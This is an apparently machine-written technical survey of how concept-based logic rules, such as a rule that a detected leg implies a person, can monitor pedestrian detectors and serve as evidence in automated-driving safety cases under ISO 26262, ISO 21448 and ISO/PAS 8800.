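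Correction could even be harmful when the detector misses a pedestrian. Suppose the "leg" model outputs 0.9 and the detector outputs 0.1 for "person". A correction can satisfy the limb rule by adding a person or by deleting the leg. Since the limb concept models are weaker than the detector, a method biased toward changing unreliable labels would tend to delete the leg, the only sign of the pedestrian.

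### When rules help training most

The standard way of calculating fuzzy penalties takes a lot of memory. A video detector may consider 55,000 candidate boxes per frame. With 200 rules, 50 labels and ten frames, a table with an entry for every combination takes about 20 GiB, and the calculation needs five such tables. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, avoided the tables by processing only the labels that appear in each rule, on average fewer than three. Training with all 243 rules then fitted on a graphics card with under 25 GiB of memory.

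They also varied how much of the labelled ROAD-R data the detector could use:

| Labelled data | No rules | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 | 24.53 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 | 26.96 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 | 31.66 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 | 34.06 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 | 33.34 |

The largest gain, about four points, came when training used a fifth of the labels. With all the labels, only Łukasiewicz logic still helped. The rules seem to replace some of the information the labels would otherwise provide. Differences of about a point are uncertain because each figure is the best result from any stage of training, and that stage was picked using the same videos as the comparison.

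Rules can also be applied to unlabelled images during training. Stoian and colleagues added as many unlabelled images as labelled ones to the 10% setting and applied the penalty to both. At first this helped only product logic, and it hurt Łukasiewicz logic. When they introduced the penalty only after a first phase of ordinary training, all three logics improved, and product logic reached 27.24, the best result at 10%. The rules only require the network's predictions to agree with each other, which is of little use while those predictions are still poor.

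Stoian and colleagues also cite earlier work that found networks tend to satisfy a rule in the easiest way. For the limb rule, the easiest way is to stop detecting legs.

In *ROAD-Waymo*, Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024) first used 251 adapted rules to check the human labels on a larger set of American driving videos. Software listed every violation and annotators corrected them, and after four rounds none remained. The annotators corrected 6,276 of roughly 54,000 labelled tracks, each of which follows one road user through a video. Checking labels may be the safest use of such rules, since a person decides in each case whether the label is wrong. Khan and colleagues then trained detectors with a penalty for breaking the rules. The biggest gains came with Gödel logic, in recognising where road users were.

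### Detectors with body parts built in

A more thorough approach is to design the detector around interpretable features from the start. *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2021) presents an early version. Its pedestrian detector learns four prototypes, which are points in the activation space of a hidden layer. Training pulls the activations at the centre of each pedestrian towards the prototypes and pushes background activations away. The detector reports a pedestrian where the activations are close enough to the prototypes, so engineers can measure how much each prototype contributed to a detection.

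The prototypes did not make the simplified detector less accurate. On street scenes with pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible, its miss rate, averaged over several false-alarm rates, was 13.78% with four prototypes and 14.90% without them. The full version of the original detector did better, at 11.00%. For heavily hidden pedestrians, the prototypes lowered the miss rate from 53.85% to 49.18%.

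These prototypes stand for whole pedestrians and have no names, so a rule about limbs cannot use them. Feifel and colleagues suggested learning parts as the next step, especially for hidden pedestrians. Feifel's 2025 dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, describes a detector that uses body parts. Its training pulls the activations for each body part towards a concept vector and keeps the activations for different parts apart. Feifel reports that the detector adapted successfully to real streets after training on labelled artificial images and unlabelled real ones.

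Built-in parts make a detection easier to explain, but they may weaken the limb rule as an alarm. If the detector derives a person from the parts it finds, it will also miss a pedestrian whose parts it overlooks, so the rule holds and raises no alarm. A "leg" model attached to an ordinary detector might still respond where the "person" output doesn't.

### What a rule loses when the network trains on it

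A detector that has never been trained on the limb rule obeys it only as a result of recognising people and limbs, but training on the rule rewards obeying it directly. Suppose a detector misses 100 pedestrians in a test set and the "leg" model responds to 60 of them, so the rule raises 60 alarms. Training can remove an alarm by making the detector find the pedestrian or by changing the activations until the "leg" model no longer responds. If it does the first for 20 pedestrians and the second for 30, alarms fall from 60 to 10, while missed pedestrians fall only from 100 to 80.

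Nobody seems to have measured this effect directly. The closest evidence is from Dankworth and colleagues, who retrained networks while keeping the concept models fixed. In VGG-16 on ordinary signs, the concept model for the word STOP had an F1 of 0.90 before retraining. Its F1 fell to 0.02 after retraining with the rule attack and to 0.01 after retraining with PGD, which does not use the rules. Further training can therefore ruin an attached concept model even when it does not involve the rules. The effect varied, and in M3 the concept models for symbols improved.

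During the same retraining with the rule attack, VGG-16's rule compliance rose from 0.910 to 0.956. That score alone would have suggested progress, although several of the concept models it depends on had stopped working.

Retraining on broken rules also did not make the rules harder to break than PGD retraining did. When Dankworth and colleagues attacked the rules again, the vision transformer for ordinary signs had a compliance of 0.56 after rule-based retraining and 0.65 after PGD retraining, compared with 0.27 before either. For the other networks on these signs, the two kinds of retraining gave nearly the same compliance. These figures are hard to interpret because the concept models were damaged.

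The workshop paper by Dankworth and colleagues anticipated the damage. It suggests freezing the layers up to the one that the concept model takes as input, or retraining the network and the concept models together or in turn. These methods keep the concept models working, but they do not make the rule an independent check again, because the network was still trained to satisfy the rule.

An engineer can hold some rules back from training and test only on those, as with test images. The held-back rules need to cover different concepts from the training rules, because a network trained on "an arm belongs to a person" has probably changed how it handles legs too. Another option is to detect body parts with a separate network, as Schwaiger and colleagues did, because training the main detector cannot change that network's features. Output correction is less of a problem if the software counts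 the violations before correcting them.

Labelled pedestrians are needed to test directly whether rule training has stopped the check from flagging missed people without fixing the misses. Before and after the training, the engineer trains a new "leg" model and measures what share of the missed pedestrians' legs it finds. If that share drops while the rule's score improves, the network has probably learned to satisfy the rule by making legs harder for the check to detect.

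## What a concept check can contribute to a safety case

A car maker that keeps the limb rule out of training still has to persuade others, such as an approval authority, that the rule's result matters. It does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree with the broadest claim at the top. Each claim rests on narrower ones below it, and the lowest rest on evidence such as test results.

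### One branch of the argument

Salay and colleagues designed a template for the part of the tree that connects crashes to a perception network's errors. The top claim sets an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by such errors. The template divides this limit among the situations in which errors are dangerous, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, and then among conditions such as fog. The bottom level consists of error rates per image, which engineers can measure. The steps above the measurements are calculations, so the argument can fail only if a measurement is wrong, a dangerous situation is missing from the list, or another part of the car does not work as assumed.

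A branch for pedestrians might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

1. The car hits crossing pedestrians because its software failed to notice them only at a stated, tolerably low rate.

2. At 50 km/h, the software must notice a pedestrian before the car is 23 metres away. The car covers 7 metres in half a second of reaction time and another 16 metres while braking at 6 m/s².

3. The software fails to do this for at most 4 of every 1,000 pedestrians.

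4. The detector alone fails for 10 of every 1,000, and the limb monitor raises an alarm in time for 6 of these 10.

The concept rule contributes the 6 in the last claim. Engineers get this number from labelled test drives by counting the alarms for pedestrians the detector missed. They also have to show that the "leg" model responds to legs, that they fixed the alarm threshold before the test, and that the car slows down when the alarm goes off.

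An average truth value of 0.99 over the test images would not help the safety case, because the number of missed pedestrians cannot be calculated from it. The rule can still be useful during development. If engineers study the lowest-scoring images, add similar ones to the training data and reduce the detector's misses from 10 to 8, the evidence in the safety case is the new miss rate.

### What the standards cover

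Three International Organization for Standardization (ISO) documents are most relevant to a safety case. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains what each of the first two covers and what the third adds. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Document | Edition | Risk it covers | Example |
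|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Electrical and electronic systems that malfunction | A memory fault corrupts the detector's weights |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Systems that work as designed but not well enough, and foreseeable misuse | The detector misses people when the sun is low |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Both kinds of risk, for parts of a car that use AI | The training images show too few people at night |

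Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver can control it. Together, these ratings determine a safety level from A to D, or no level if the risk is low. Abbaspour and colleagues warn against ignoring parts without a level. In their example, software wrongly decides that a road is suitable for hands-off driving. The function that makes this decision got no level because the driver remains responsible, but an analysis under ISO 21448 still found a risk of severe injury that needed further assessment.

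A missed pedestrian usually falls under ISO 21448, since nothing in the car has broken. Engineers applying it set acceptance criteria, such as a risk no greater than that of a competent human driver, and derive testable targets from them.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. According to its introduction, detailed requirements are not possible because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. The document instead sets out principles for building a safety argument for each project. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as published and due for revision. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety evidence for automated driving, uses the 2018 and 2022 editions of the other two standards.

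None of the three standards settles whether a concept rule counts as evidence. Pavlitska and colleagues note that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 never explicitly mention neural networks. However, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, point out that ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether machine-learning software bases its decisions on relevant data and not on artefacts. Engineers can make the result of this analysis a pass-or-fail criterion. The stop-sign rule about red colour and eight sides fits this description well. ISO/PAS 8800 lists explainability as a safety-related property, but only in an informative annex, so a car maker does not have to show it.

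### A stop-sign detector without explanations

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a stop sign detector. It derives three requirements from the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles and from an analysis of false detections. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report one where there is none in at most 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

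Engineers cannot easily train a network on three separate requirements, so Hawkins replaces them with one measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must also reach 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. People who did not develop the detector assemble the final test images. The selected detector kept its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reached a strength of 0.5.

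All of this evidence is about performance, and the worked example uses no explanation of how the network recognises a sign. A concept rule could contribute because ISO/PAS 8800 also requires evidence for the "absence of unintended functionality and properties". A network that recognises a stop sign only by the word STOP has an unintended property. But testing on images with half the sign hidden might also reveal this, and would measure the resulting misses directly. The rule would mainly help by showing engineers early which images to collect.

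Hawkins also asks for a justification that the threshold of 0.90 satisfies the three original requirements. A pass mark for a rule score would need the same kind of justification, and the limb-rule experiments don't provide one.

### Do explanations count as evidence?

Priyadershi and colleagues judged six explanation methods by the type of output each produces. They derived 19 criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and a guidance document from the University of York, and sorted them into seven stages of a car's safety work. A method gets two points on a criterion if its output could in principle contain what the criterion requires, one if it could only partly do so, and none if it couldn't.

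For example, engineers who identify hazards have to describe how a condition such as fog leads step by step to dangerous behaviour. SHAP returns a list of features ranked by importance, and computing that list more accurately would not add the steps. A structural causal model does include the steps, because it is a graph of which variables influence which others. On the four criteria for this stage, the causal model scored all 8 points, and the best method without causal structure scored 3. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that causal methods are necessary for identifying hazards, investigating incidents and managing data.

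Concept methods were not among the six, but by the same reasoning the limb rule would fail the criterion about steps, since "a leg belongs to a person" does not describe what causes a miss. The rule would do better as a monitor in a moving car, because a concept score is the type of signal the criteria require there, one that is fast enough, detects anomalies and updates continuously.

This scoring does not consider whether the output is correct. Priyadershi and colleagues fitted a causal model to a driving system under seven kinds of disturbance, such as darkness and rain, and the model found the effects of only three. A simple comparison of disturbed and undisturbed images found all seven. They accept that a method of the wrong type can still be useful for screening, as long as nobody presents it as the main causal evidence. They all work for NVIDIA and did the scoring themselves, but they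 plan to have outside raters repeat it. Their result also depends on reading "causal" in the standards in a strict mathematical sense.

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification from the German-speaking countries. Almost all doubted that anyone can truly measure explainability, at least without user studies. Some expected explanations to play only a minor part in certification, because they thought performance thresholds were already enough and explanations of complex systems were either unreliable or too complicated to help. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, said that certification exists to prevent harmful defects and that explanations had helped them find such defects early. Even they saw explanations as a small piece of evidence beside testing and formal proofs.

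Two interviewees pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence has the form a standard requires, and assume that it is correct. This is especially serious for concept checks, because an explanation method can produce wrong evidence even when nobody intends to deceive. If a "leg" model has learned to recognize pavement, its evidence will be wrong, and under current practice the certifier would probably not notice.

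*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sorts evidence into four categories: measured failure rates of the whole system, tests for specific weaknesses of the network, measures that act while the car drives, and measures taken during design. Methods that examine a network's internals belong to the second category. Burton considers them supporting evidence because what they measure does not necessarily lead to errors.

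The limb rule moves from the second category to the third if it is used as a monitor. The relevant number is then its diagnostic coverage, the share of a given type of error that it catches. In the branch above, that is 6 out of 10. Burton warns that there may be no effective measure of this kind for missed objects, in which case the detector itself has to be better.

In the 2022 thesis, Schwalbe argues for concept analysis, starting from requirements such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", which a detector's output classes cannot express. Schwalbe also provides a template for a safety argument, reviews other kinds of evidence, and concludes that they leave a gap that concept methods can fill. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) proposed using concepts to divide a network into modules that engineers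 can verify separately, as they do with conventional software.

Schwalbe's argument shows that some requirements need concepts, but not that a particular concept model detects those concepts correctly, which worries Fresz's two interviewees. This concern matters much less for a monitor shown to catch 6 of 10 missed pedestrians on representative roads than for a claim that a network recognises stop signs for the right reasons. For such a claim, engineers must also include the tests of the concept models in the safety case.

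### Who the rule leaves out

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. The limb rule adds a second such gap, because the intention is to protect everybody on the road but the rule recognises people by an eye, an arm, a wrist, a leg or an ankle.

A wheelchair user under a blanket seen from behind, a small child in a pushchair, or someone in a long coat behind an umbrella may show none of these concepts. The rule's condition is then false, so the rule holds and the monitor raises no alarm even if the detector misses the person. These people are no worse off than they would be without a monitor, but the safety case's claim of protection is false for them.

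Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 pedestrians in the illustrative branch belong to this group, and that 2 of the 10 misses are among them. The monitor catches 6 of the other 8 misses but neither of these 2. Overall, 4 of the 1,000 pedestrians remain unnoticed, the same total as in the branch. But the rate of unnoticed pedestrians is 2 in 20 for the group and 2 in 980 for everyone else, so it is 49 times as high for the group.

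A test set with 20 such people is also far too small, because even if the detector found all of them, its true miss rate for the group could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Engineers would need a separate claim for each group and enough images to support each claim.

Burton notes that even "detect a pedestrian in the road" is not a usable requirement until someone has defined what counts as a pedestrian. Two experts in Fresz's study thought technical committees are poorly equipped to settle such questions, which are social and political. At the least, a car maker could write down which people the rule cannot recognise and ask organisations of disabled people to review the list.

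### Checking the tool that does the checking

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in the software tools that engineers use to develop AI, but ISO states that the document gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI methods. A concept model used in the laboratory is such a tool because it learned its task from examples.

When the same model runs in the car, it is an AI component that serves as a safety mechanism, a use that ISO explicitly includes. This model of a few hundred weights may therefore need its own safety requirements on the road, but there is little specific guidance for using it in the laboratory, where its results can decide whether a detector goes on the road at all. The stricter treatment would be sensible in both places, with requirements for the training images, a measured error rate and a test set from people who did not build the model.

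Engineers also have to repeat this work for each new version of the detector, since further training can ruin a concept model, as it did in the experiments by Dankworth and colleagues.

### Whether the test covers the road

Hawkins lists six conditions for the stop-sign detector, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, hidden area and damage. These give 4 · 4 · 4 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 1,728 combinations. The data set in the example has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind, which is less than one image per combination. Some combinations, such as strong glare in thick fog, may not occur. Hawkins fills gaps with artificial rain, fog and glare.

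A concept check needs even more data, because its coverage can only be measured on the detector's misses, and a good detector has few of them under any one condition. There might be enough misses in bright daylight but only two or three on a wet road at night.

Conventional testing assumes that the result of one test holds for all similar cases. An expert in Fresz's study pointed out that this assumption breaks down for neural networks, because it is difficult to say which cases are similar. Two images that look alike to a person can produce quite different activations. Burton also points out that the failure rate on a test set equals the rate on the road only if each condition is as common in the test set as on the road, and nobody knows exactly how often each one occurs there.

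### When the detector and its monitor fail together

A concept model reads activations from one layer of the detector, so the monitor can catch only people whom the detector loses after that layer, for example when the clean-up step deletes a box. If the early layers produce the same 256 numbers for a dark-coated pedestrian's part of the grid as for wet asphalt, neither the later layers nor the "leg" model can distinguish her from the asphalt.

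Nagao and Machida (2026) found in a driving simulator that two separate detectors also make many of the same mistakes (*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*). They measured how often all the detectors in a group got the same thing wrong, counting both missed objects and false reports. No method of combining the detectors can correct an error they all share.

The table gives the share of errors that two detectors had in common, averaged over 2,000 images. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the most that the two could share if their errors were unrelated.

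| Pair of detectors | Shared errors | Maximum if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, from the same family | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS, with different designs | 7.8% | 3.0% |

YOLOv8n alone was wrong in 19.4% of cases. Another model from the same family repeated three quarters of these errors, while a detector with a different design repeated fewer than half. Even the detectors with different designs shared more than twice as many errors as they would if their errors were independent, presumably because some objects are hard for every detector. Adding a different model also helped more than adding a camera. One different model on the same image reduced the cases in which every detector was wrong to 9.6%, about as much as running the same model on four more cameras a few decimetres apart (9.7%).

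These numbers are upper limits on what a combination can achieve. Accepting everything that any detector reports also means accepting all their false reports. The best single detector had a mean average precision of 0.588, and the best combination of up to five models, a vote among four, reached 0.609.

Nobody has measured the shared errors of a detector and its concept models in this way. They probably share more errors than two YOLO models do, because two YOLO models process the image separately. Schwaiger and colleagues showed with their joint network that a monitor can share features with the detector and still be useful. In a safety case, though, engineers cannot multiply the detector's miss rate by the monitor's as if the two failed independently. They have to measure the monitor on the detector's actual misses. A monitor that uses radar, which Burton suggests for finding missed objects,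 would share neither the camera nor the network layers with the detector.

### Six catches and 360 false alarms

The illustrative branch counted only the monitor's successes. Suppose the monitor also raises a false alarm on 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, it raises one every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour. If the car passes 100 pedestrians an hour, the detector misses one of them, and the monitor catches such misses 60% of the time. About one alarm in 600 is real, and a car that brakes at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

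Reacting only to alarms that last for three frames in a row would not remove persistent false alarms, such as those caused by a tree trunk that looks like a leg and stays in view. If each false alarm lasts for a full second, the same 1% of frames amounts to one false alarm every 100 seconds, and waiting for three frames removes none of them. If false alarms instead occurred independently from frame to frame, waiting would leave about one every 28 hours. Ignoring alarms outside the car's path would probably help more than waiting for three frames.

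The catch rate is also uncertain. If the check catches 6 of 10 misses, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%. At 26%, more than 7 of every 1,000 pedestrians would remain unnoticed, not 4. With 60 catches out of 100 misses, the interval narrows to between 50% and 70%. But if the detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred, collecting 100 misses takes 10,000 labelled pedestrians for each driving condition the engineers want to make a claim about.

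### A monitor for driving conditions

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that applies fuzzy logic to driving conditions rather than to the network's activations. These conditions include the weather, road type, time of day, and image brightness and contrast. The monitor learns typical combinations of conditions and whether the detector tends to miss objects in them. Each new image belongs to a combination to a degree between 0 and 1, depending on how closely it resembles the typical case.

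Salvi and colleagues tested this with a version of the YOLO detector on street scenes. The monitor found ten combinations, two of which were linked to unreliable detection: dark images of city streets on clear nights and certain images of city streets on overcast days. They excluded these two from the conditions in which the car may use the detector. An engineer can read and question these exclusions, which is hard to do with a concept vector.

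Salvi and colleagues also used the template by Salay and colleagues to build a safety case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The detector missed something relevant in 23% of cases, after an allowance for sampling error. A stopped vehicle appears every 500 metres, or 0.0022 times per frame at 40 km/h and ten frames a second. They assume that every miss leads to a crash. Multiplying the two rates gives a crash probability of about 0.0005 per frame, or roughly one crash every three minutes.

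Such a car could not go on the road, but the number is deliberately pessimistic. According to the paper, a crash takes 14 misses in a row, nine before the software loses track of the vehicle and five more before braking is too late. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so misses are not independent, and the true figure is somewhere between the two. A useful safety case, including one that uses the limb rule, would have to measure runs of misses directly.

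In the road test, the monitor caught none of the dangerous misses, which occurred in about 0.5% of the images, and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the images. A neural network trained for the same task caught about 85% of the dangerous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of the images. Salvi and colleagues still describe their monitor as improving safety more than its rivals did, and argue that it had little left to catch because they had already excluded the worst conditions.

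A monitor for conditions cannot show that the detector has missed a child on a street where it found everyone a second earlier. A limb monitor can in principle detect the miss and indicate where the child is. A safety case could use the first to determine whether the car may rely on the detector at all and the second to look for individual misses, but both would need better results than these.

### Driving systems that also use language

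Some newer driving systems are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and written instructions and produce a planned path, often with a sentence explaining it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety case for one of them, SimLingo, which drives in a simulator. It uses the same kind of argument tree and the same method of hazard analysis as safety cases for other cars. Most of the new material is about instructions. The system has to follow safe ones and refuse dangerous ones, such as an order to reverse towards a pedestrian. Processing the camera images properly remains one of the goals, so missed pedestrians are still a concern.

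A vision-language-action model's written explanations are a poor substitute for a concept check. Priyadershi and colleagues altered the images given to one such model and looked at the cases where its planned path changed most. The written explanation changed in only 48% of them. In one case, a change in brightness moved the planned path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal, but the explanation stayed the same.

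The limb rule does not transfer directly to a system that goes straight from images to a path, because such a system may have no output for "person". Engineers could add a concept model for "person" as well, but the rule would then compare two concept models, neither of which controls the car. Satisfying the rule would therefore not show that the car reacts to people.

Alternatively, the rule could end in an action, as in "if there is a leg in the car's lane, the planned speed falls." This would test what the car does, but the rule would also hold whenever the car was already slowing for a red light, whether or not the system had noticed the pedestrian.
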